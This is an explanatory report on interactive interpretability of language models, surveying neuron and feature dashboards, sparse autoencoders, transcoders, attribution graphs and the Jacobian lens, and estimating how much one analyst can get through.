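# Can people exploring neural networks by hand keep up with frontier models?

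## What is interactive exploration, and what would it mean for it to scale?

Interactive exploration means studying a trained neural network by hand. A researcher uses a visual tool to browse the network's internal parts, guesses what one of them does and tests the guess immediately. It is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and it suits questions that nobody can yet state precisely. Brath, Keim and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* that exploring models with millions or billions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) was too open-ended for automatic methods alone. Since then, the largest models have passed a trillion parameters, and language models have begun to write the explanations and run the experiments themselves.

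### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons. At each position, a neuron outputs a single number, its activation, which measures how strongly it responds.

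*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which is about the smallest model that has all of these pieces. Each token of a sentence gives 512 activations. The natural way to interpret them is to collect, for each neuron, the passages on which its activation is high. This sometimes works, but for one neuron in this model the passages were a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A researcher who sees a high activation on that neuron can infer very little about the sentence that caused it.

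Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation. A feature is, roughly, a pattern that the model keeps track of, such as the text being Korean. It corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons that rise and fall together. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but for many more at smaller angles. Elhage and colleagues made a toy network compress five features into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rare. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. In a network that stores features this way, which is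 called superposition, a single neuron takes part in many features.

Bricken and colleagues point out that a neuron may end up mixed even without such crowding. In a simple example, one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common patterns, A to D, never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

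A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the list of activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of that feature on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the $f_i$, which pushes nearly all of them to zero on any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion sets of activations and looked most closely at a version with 4,096 features for the 512 neurons. The typical feature was easier to interpret than the typical neuron. Features come out of training without names, however, so someone or something still has to work out what each of the 4,096 stands for.

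An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computes with it. A transcoder instead learns to imitate the MLP, predicting its output from its input, also using a few active features. Researchers can then trace how one feature affects the next and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which on a single prompt. The imitation is rough. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They therefore check their findings by altering the same features in the original model.

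Researchers now disagree about whether explorers need these second networks. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata roughly estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but concedes that the figure depends on how weak an activation one tries to explain and what one counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that looks more muddled than it is. It responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper).

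Some evidence also suggests that much of neurons' activity is too weak to matter. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figures come from that one model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for analysis as SAE features. If these groups are right, explorers don't need to train a second network, but they still have many neurons to read. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 458,752 of them, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

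### The explorer's loop

In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) broke the explorer's routine into steps so they could build a tool for it. The word "interest", one of their examples of an awkward search, helps show why each step is there. They worked with Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. An SAE with 16,384 features on each layer gives about 426,000 features to choose from.

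The explorer begins by searching the features or looking over a map of them. A search for "interest" may turn up features to do with lending, with hobbies and with paying attention. Suppose the explorer picks one that looks financial. Its dashboard, a page about that single feature, shows the passages that activate it most. After reading a few dozen, the explorer guesses that the feature represents interest on loans, then types in new sentences to test the guess. If "she lost interest in chess" activates the feature as strongly as "the bank raised its interest rate", the feature responds to the word in any sense and the guess was wrong. If "the mortgage costs five percent a year" activates it, the feature probably covers borrowing more widely.

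After typing in sentences to see what the feature responds to, the explorer can learn what it does by steering, which means raising or lowering the feature's activation while the model runs and reading the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that later layers read, so a higher activation adds more of the same vector. If the model's text now drifts toward lending, the guess has passed a causal test. If nothing changes, the explorer goes back to the examples.

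Understanding often comes from going back. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The tool used only the preceding text, so it did not show the connection.

The loop mostly yields hypotheses. In a joint review by several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare open-ended exploration to the cataloguing of finch beaks that helped inspire the theory of evolution, with targeted experiments coming afterward. Brath and colleagues similarly see little use for interactive displays in confirming a formal hypothesis with numbers or in well-defined tasks like searching text. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of an explorer, because someone who reads forty features and comes away with one idea that nobody had thought to test may have used the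 time well.

Two automated methods now do parts of the same work. One is one-pass labelling, in which a language model writes a short description of a feature from its strongest examples, and the description isn't tested. Marcílio-Jr and Eler labelled 36,864 features of a small model this way in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), using the top sixteen passages for each.

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs the exploration loop itself. It writes a hypothesis about what activates a feature, writes texts that should and should not activate it, reads the real activations and revises the hypothesis. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs this loop three times by default, with targets of 80 percent accuracy on its tests and 85 percent confidence.

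### Three meanings of "scale"

Asking whether exploration scales may mean asking whether anyone can examine every component of a large model. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. At one minute per feature, a person working full time would need about 250 years to examine them all. This estimate supports Marcílio-Jr and Eler's assumption that people can examine only a small fraction of the features in a modern SAE.

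Or the question may be whether a person can find out one thing about a large model, such as why it gave a particular wrong answer, with a reasonable amount of time and computing. The total number of features matters much less here, because only about a hundred are active on any one token. Ameisen and colleagues typically discard nine-tenths of the nodes in an attribution graph and lose only about 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links remain, but a patient person can trace a path through them. Training the transcoder takes a lot of computing, but the same transcoder can be used for every later question.

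Much of the practical demand is for these narrower answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely, but has shifted over the past year toward nearer-term safety problems, such as tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

Finally, scaling can mean that the software stays responsive as the model grows. Designers usually achieve this by computing results in advance or showing less at once. *LensLapse* (2026) presents a browser tool for watching a model's predictions form during training. Its slider moves quickly between saved stages of training because the results for each are computed beforehand, but users can run live tests on only some of those stages. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map shows a few landmark features first and adds their neighbours when the user zooms in. They intend the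 design for millions of features but demonstrated it on 36,864.

The answer may well differ between the three. A map may let people scroll smoothly through a million features even though nobody has read them, and a researcher may find out exactly why a huge model gave one bad answer while knowing almost nothing else about the model. Exploration by hand could fail completely at coverage and still be the best way to settle certain questions.

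### Which models are at the frontier, and who can open them

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so which models qualify changes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December 2026, with 368 points on an index that tracks capability over time. The best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

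Legislators need a more fixed definition of a frontier model. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A model above that threshold stays above it even when newer models are far more capable, so capability is a more useful test of what counts as frontier when asking whether people can keep up.

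Reading a neuron's activation requires running the model with access to its weights, the learned parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and let outsiders send and receive text, so an outsider can study everything Claude Fable 5.2 writes but can't read its neurons' activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) complains that nobody outside knows whether the recent neuron findings hold for the companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of the findings probably do.

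A few invited groups get closer access. In November 2026 OpenAI named staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for an agreed scope and a secure environment on the company's premises. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

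Everyone else has to use open-weight models, which by Raschka's measure are only about three months behind the frontier. Cammarata reports similar results for neurons in open models of up to trillions of parameters. The tools for tracing computation are less advanced. The public library for attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues describe supported three models, with roughly one, two and four billion parameters. Much of the published evidence on exploring by hand therefore comes either from models far smaller than frontier models or from staff at the companies that own the frontier models.

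## How do the exploration tools work?

Nearly every exploration tool starts by running a model on some input and recording its activations. The calculations that follow determine what a person sees, which may be a picture of what activates one neuron, a page about one feature, a diagram of one prediction or a list of words for one layer.

### Pictures and maps of image models

Researchers built the earliest of these tools for image classifiers. In feature visualisation, software starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise a chosen neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. After many rounds, the user has a synthetic picture, perhaps of dog snouts or brick arches, and has to recognise what it shows.

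In 2019, researchers at OpenAI and Google extended this from one neuron to a whole layer with the Activation Atlas. They ran a million photographs through a classifier called InceptionV1, took one set of activations from each and arranged the sets on a plane with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into cells, averaged the activations in each cell and made a synthetic picture of each average. A user could zoom in on the map or look only at the cells that favoured a particular label. Comparing the cells for "frying pan" and "wok" showed that the classifier associated noodles with woks, and pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan could change its answer to "wok".

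InceptionV1 has only about seven million parameters. Feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels until a neuron responds strongly, is also awkward for language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. Most tools for language models instead show real passages that strongly activate a neuron.

### Following information between layers

Many early tools for transformers displayed attention. An attention block contains several heads. At every position, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to one, and copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. An attention map shows these weights as a grid. It is easy to read, but a large weight doesn't prove that the copied information mattered. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second grid beside it, showing how much each head and token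 contributed to the block's output.

Their tool also draws the route information took to reach a prediction. It works backward from the predicted token and keeps only the connections whose importance passes a threshold the user sets. This takes one run of the model and is about 100 times faster than the usual alternative, which reruns the model for every part it tests.

The user sees tokens across the screen and layers going up, with green lines for the surviving attention links and purple squares for the MLPs. Clicking a line shows the attention head most responsible for it. Clicking a square lists the neurons that contributed most at that step, which are not always the most active ones. Clicking a point between two blocks applies the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, runs the model's final output step on its intermediate state, and lists the resulting words.

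In one example, the small model OPT-125m is told that a war began in 1732 and has to predict the year it ended. The tool shows that the MLP on layer 10 raises the scores of numbers above 32. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters. The tool can identify the neurons behind a prediction, but the user still has to find out what each one responds to.

### Feature dashboards

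To make a feature's dashboard, software runs the model over a large body of text and records the feature's activation on every token. It then usually sorts the activations into bands by strength and shows a random selection of passages from each band, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. Readers can usually form a guess about what the feature responds to from the strongest passages, then check it against the weaker ones. The dashboard also lists the output tokens that the feature pushes up or down the most.

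Neuronpedia, an open-source website, publishes dashboards for many open models. On its *Gemma-3-27B* page, users can hover over a feature to see a preview and click to lock it so they can interact with it. They can also search the written explanations, jump to a feature by number or ask for a random one.

Language models write many of those explanations, and their mistakes help show how to read a dashboard. Johnny Lin, who leads Neuronpedia, gives an example in his 2025 post *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. An older labelling method described one feature as "citation numbers". In the passages that activated it most, the token after the highlighted one was always "8", so the feature was predicting an 8. The list of promoted tokens would not have helped, because it had nothing to do with 8. The newer method, which also gives the labelling model the tokens that come next, labelled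 the feature "say 8".

People misread dashboards too. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. They had taken it for a feature that represents any sum ending in 5 when they looked only at the passages on its dashboard. They could check arithmetic features more strictly by plotting each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible case for a feature related to, say, refusing a request, so a similar mistake there could easily go unnoticed.

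For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind built a feature-browsing demonstration for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model. Neuronpedia announced material on a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in November 2025. Anthropic has published thousands of dashboards for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size it does not disclose. A year later, Neuronpedia also returned to neurons, adding 8.6 million from nine models.

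### Building an attribution graph

A dashboard describes a feature across many texts, whereas an attribution graph shows how features combined on a single prompt. Building one starts with a replacement model, in which a transcoder's features take over from the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones:

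$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the running total that layer $\ell$ reads, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ come from training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training would take roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a two-billion-parameter model.

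Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced them to features in the first layer. But the ordinary graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph is inaccurate.

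The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention weights and normalisation factors (numbers that rescale the running total) into the replacement. They then add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the replacement's imitation of it. The result, called the local replacement model, matches the original's output exactly. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

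Copying those numbers also makes the arithmetic linear. With attention and normalisation fixed, what reaches a feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that stays constant for this prompt. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto an Austin feature, it contributes 2. Adding up all the incoming links gives the target's total before its threshold. The software finds every link into one target with a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to trace a result back to its causes, and then moves on to the next target.

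The finished graph has nodes for features, prompt words, likely outputs and error terms. Error nodes have links going out but none coming in, so a trail traced back to one ends there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, and the software prunes them by their influence on the output. It ignores plus and minus signs, rescales the links into each node so that they add up to one, and stores them in a matrix $A$. The matrix $A^2$ then gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. Total influence by every route is

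$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the likely outputs and keeps the top ones until they account for 80 percent of the total influence. A second pass keeps the links that carry 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, but the choice greatly affects the size and completeness of the graph. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group", a node threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, the default of 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for, was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58 respectively.

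### Tracing the Dallas graph

The best-known graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Hanna and colleagues did the same for Gemma-2-2b with circuit-tracer, the open library which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Anyone can follow their steps on Neuronpedia without writing code.

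The user clicks "+ New Graph", picks the model, types the prompt and clicks "Generate Graph". A few seconds later, the graph appears in a window with four panes. The first shows the whole graph, with the prompt along the bottom and the possible answers at the top. The second lists the strongest links into and out of the selected node. The third shows the dashboard for that node's feature, and the fourth is an empty space for a smaller diagram.

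Clicking "Austin" at the top brings up the nodes that contributed to it. Several belong to the last word of the prompt, "is", where the model produces its answer. One is feature 5943 in layer 21, and its dashboard shows that the tokens it promotes are all cities. The user clicks "Edit" to name it, then Ctrl-clicks (Cmd-clicks on a Mac) to pin it to the smaller diagram. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists these controls.

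The user then works backward through the links. Some lead to the word "Dallas", where six features between layers 4 and 20 relate to Texas. Others lead to "capital" and "state". Holding the G key and clicking groups similar features into a supernode, and clicking the label names it. The annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues link to has 26 pinned nodes, which are the answer, three words of the prompt and 22 features, 19 of them in five supernodes that include "Texas" and "capital cities / say a capital city". The diagram is now small enough to read at a glance, and it suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

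So far this is only a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it on the real model, the user clicks "Steer" and pushes a supernode's activations below zero. Another 2025 post by Lin, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports that suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer from Austin to Texas, while suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to Albany, the capital of New York. As the diagram would predict, the model in the second case still named a state capital, but the wrong one.

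A stricter test replaces Texas with another state. Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt and, in layers 16 to 21, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" dropped from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent. A model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin could not produce this result. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of a direct shortcut working alongside the two-step route, so the two explanations can both be true.

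Some successful tests are only weak evidence that the graph is right. Changing one feature will almost always affect its immediate neighbours as the graph predicts, because both the graph and the test use the same weights. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues often find that setting a feature to zero isn't enough to change the answer, so they use negative values, and they usually report the range of layers with the largest effect. They got a better idea of how far to trust the links by switching off every feature in turn on 20 prompts. The rank correlation between a link's predicted influence and the actual effect was 0.72.

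### What the software leaves to the analyst

The analyst chooses a prompt, and the software computes the activations and links and prunes the graph before displaying it. Choosing a good prompt matters because each graph accounts for only one next token. For an acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues ended the prompt at "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which left only the token "DAG" to explain.

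Analysts learn almost nothing from the graphs of some prompts, whatever they do. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but can't show why the model attended to that word, because it treats attention as fixed. Graphs of multiple-choice questions have the same problem. The research group OpenMOSS has since built replacement models that cover attention too, and Neuronpedia now has a version of the Dallas graph made with them. In a different failure, nearly all the nodes above the garbled words in a request for malware were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

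Graphs also show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which become inactive when it recognises a name. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to suspect that recognition mattered before they could choose that comparison.

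Naming the nodes also takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Grouping nodes is harder to automate because the right groups depend on the prompt. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. They belong together only because the word starts with D, which would be irrelevant on most other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried several clustering methods, but none covered every grouping they needed. However, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports that a later language-model pipeline found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

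The analyst also has to decide when to stop, since no score shows when the diagram is finished. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* quotes an estimate that an experienced analyst spends about two hours on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". They ask readers to judge the groups for themselves. Lindsey and colleagues guard against one kind of wishful thinking by fixing the names and groups before they run any interventions. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

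Hanna and colleagues tested circuit-tracer on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The PyPI page, which belongs to a copy of the library, also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion, but warns that the software they need is experimental. When Lin described Neuronpedia's web version in August 2025, it handled only models of two and four billion parameters and prompts of up to 64 tokens, partly because graphs grow with the prompt. Arora and colleagues offer a way around the shortage of transcoders, which is to use the model's own neurons. They repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies this way and got similar results.

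### The Jacobian lens

The newest of the main tools produces words directly, so nobody has to name features first. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It improves on the logit lens, which treats the model's state halfway through as if it were already the final state. This works well in the last few layers and badly in earlier ones, because the remaining layers would still have transformed the state. The Jacobian lens estimates what those layers do on average:

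$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the first formula, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the running total at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The derivative measures how a small change there would shift the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. In the second formula, $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Because of the averaging, the top-scoring words are ones that this state would tend to make the model produce in general, even if the model is about to produce something else.

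The user sees a table with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the top word, hovering over it brings up more words, and pinning a word plots its rank across the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but "halfway" and "done" ranked highly in the table although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

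Researchers test a guess by swapping one word for another inside the model. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the table shows "spider" in the middle layers. The lens gives each word a direction, so the researchers can measure how much of the state lies along "spider" and how much along "ant". Exchanging the two amounts, with everything else left unchanged, changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the matching answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

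The lens has been used on larger models than the other tools have. Gurnee and colleagues used it on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The lens needs only one matrix per layer, so there is no transcoder to train.

The J-lens may suit some models better than others. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compared it with the older logit lens on two small models from 2019, and the logit lens did better on all 11 layers of one and 22 of 23 layers of the other. This is a reason for caution when studying small models, but it doesn't undo the swapping results on the much larger Claude models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the J-lens's errors to noisy positions that distort the average. Their revised version, shown on the 27-billion-parameter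 Qwen3.6, mostly discards these positions and finds hidden middle steps more reliably. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the lens will be useful, for example in suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour, but limited.

The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the part of the state it describes never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation. A model can therefore use information that never shows up in the table. For example, Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but numbers appeared in the table only when the researchers asked a question that depended on the count.

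## How much can one analyst get through?

All of these tools still require a person to read, name and test what the software displays, and hardly anyone has timed that work. Most published figures are researchers' passing remarks about their own projects. According to those remarks, analyzing one attribution graph takes a few hours. The time for a single neuron ranges from a glance to weeks, depending on how sure the analyst wants to be.

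### Hours per graph

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which presented attribution graphs to a general audience. It reports that understanding the graphs took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Anthropic didn't say how many people or prompts this was based on, so the figure is an informed estimate rather than a measurement.

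*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) takes its estimate of about two hours for an experienced analyst from a video panel. The panel included Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, two of the lead researchers behind Anthropic's graphs, so the estimate is hardly independent evidence.

Analyzing a graph by hand takes hours partly because the graphs are so large. Birardi and Paulo report that a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2b usually gives a graph of 600 to 5,000 features. Their graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182, so reading them all in two hours would leave about six seconds for each. The person who annotated the public graph for the same prompt pinned only about twenty features, so much of the skill must lie in deciding what to skip. Birardi and Paulo's own software, which sorts features by fixed rules, processes a prompt in 14 to 24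 minutes on one GPU.

Other papers describe the work as slow but give no number. *ADAG* (2026) calls it ad hoc and dependent on extensive analysis by researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) says that earlier such studies typically took several people and a lot of time. Both papers present software meant to take over this work, which is some reason to stress how laborious it is.

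Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, though they said the share was difficult to quantify precisely. If each graph takes two hours, whether or not it succeeds, one satisfying answer takes eight hours, and an analyst working 2,000 hours a year gets about 250 of them. The real time per answer may be lower, because an analyst can give up early on a graph full of error nodes. It will be higher for beginners, since Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes some time to learn.

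An analyst who finds no sign of a mechanism can't always conclude that it's absent. Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before it writes the line, and found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. An analyst probably couldn't tell which by spending longer on the same graph.

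Answering a whole research question takes longer than reading one graph. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small study of Gemma-2-2b, tested whether an analyst can make sense of ordinary neurons after narrowing them down to the ones that most affect the model's answer. Its author reports spending about 20 hours on it over eight days. At 20 hours each, about 100 such studies would fit in a full-time working year. Totals like this are rare and useful, but the author did the work for an application to a research training programme and may have been aiming for a set number of hours.

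### A glance or several months per neuron

How long it takes to analyze a neuron depends mostly on what counts as understanding it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Yet they report understanding the basics at first glance, from the kind of synthetic pictures and example images that a website can show in seconds.

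They spent much of the extra time ruling out other explanations. For example, many of the images that most strongly activated one of the neurons were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The researchers traced which parts of each image caused the response, rotated images to see when the response faded, and drew artificial curves and angles to test the limits of what the neuron responded to.

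Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, to check whether the neuron responded to what a person would call a curve. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and struggled to tell faint curves from illusions. The neuron had responded to some images that Cammarata had not marked as curves, and tracing the response showed that many of them did contain subtle curves. Labels may therefore become less accurate over long sessions.

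Researchers who want to rate many components have to spend less time on each. In the 2023 study of the one-layer model with 512 neurons, one researcher scored 162 features and neurons by hand in a blinded test. To avoid being misled by the strongest examples, the researcher judged weak, middling and strong activations separately, giving 412 scores in total. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a 0 meant the scorer couldn't form a guess.

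The 412 scores are an actual count, but they don't give an hourly rate on their own. They cover less than 4 percent of the features and neurons in a tiny model. The researchers called the method labour-intensive and used Claude to analyse features on a larger scale.

Recruiting more people is another way to get more explanations. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small, and soon became a game in which players looked at what activated a neuron and wrote an explanation. According to Lin's *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so 10,000 explanations could cover little more than a quarter of them, even if each was for a different neuron.

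Early on, the site also limited each player to three explanations a day, at a time when scoring each one cost $0.24. The scores are doubtful too, because the language model that produced them often ignored context. If a neuron's strongest examples were "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" would often score higher than the more accurate "cat with a color before it". Players who looked carefully may have lost points for it, so the comparison with GPT-4 could be unfair in either direction.

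Paying people to do this work doesn't guarantee its quality. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge descriptions of neurons in image models. The paper describes these workers as non-experts who often make mistakes.

Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes the site's new purpose as hosting dashboards and other tools for researchers. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million explanations, about 5,000 times as many as the players had written and more than could have been produced without automatic labelling.

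### What have user studies measured?

A user study could measure the rate reliably by timing people as they work through a set of features. Two studies of exploration tools instead tested whether people found the tools useful and easy to use.

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models. Three had experience in explaining AI systems. The students explored Gemma-2-2b, which has only about two billion parameters. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had another 20 minutes to choose their own topic, such as food or history, and to find and validate at least one feature related to it.

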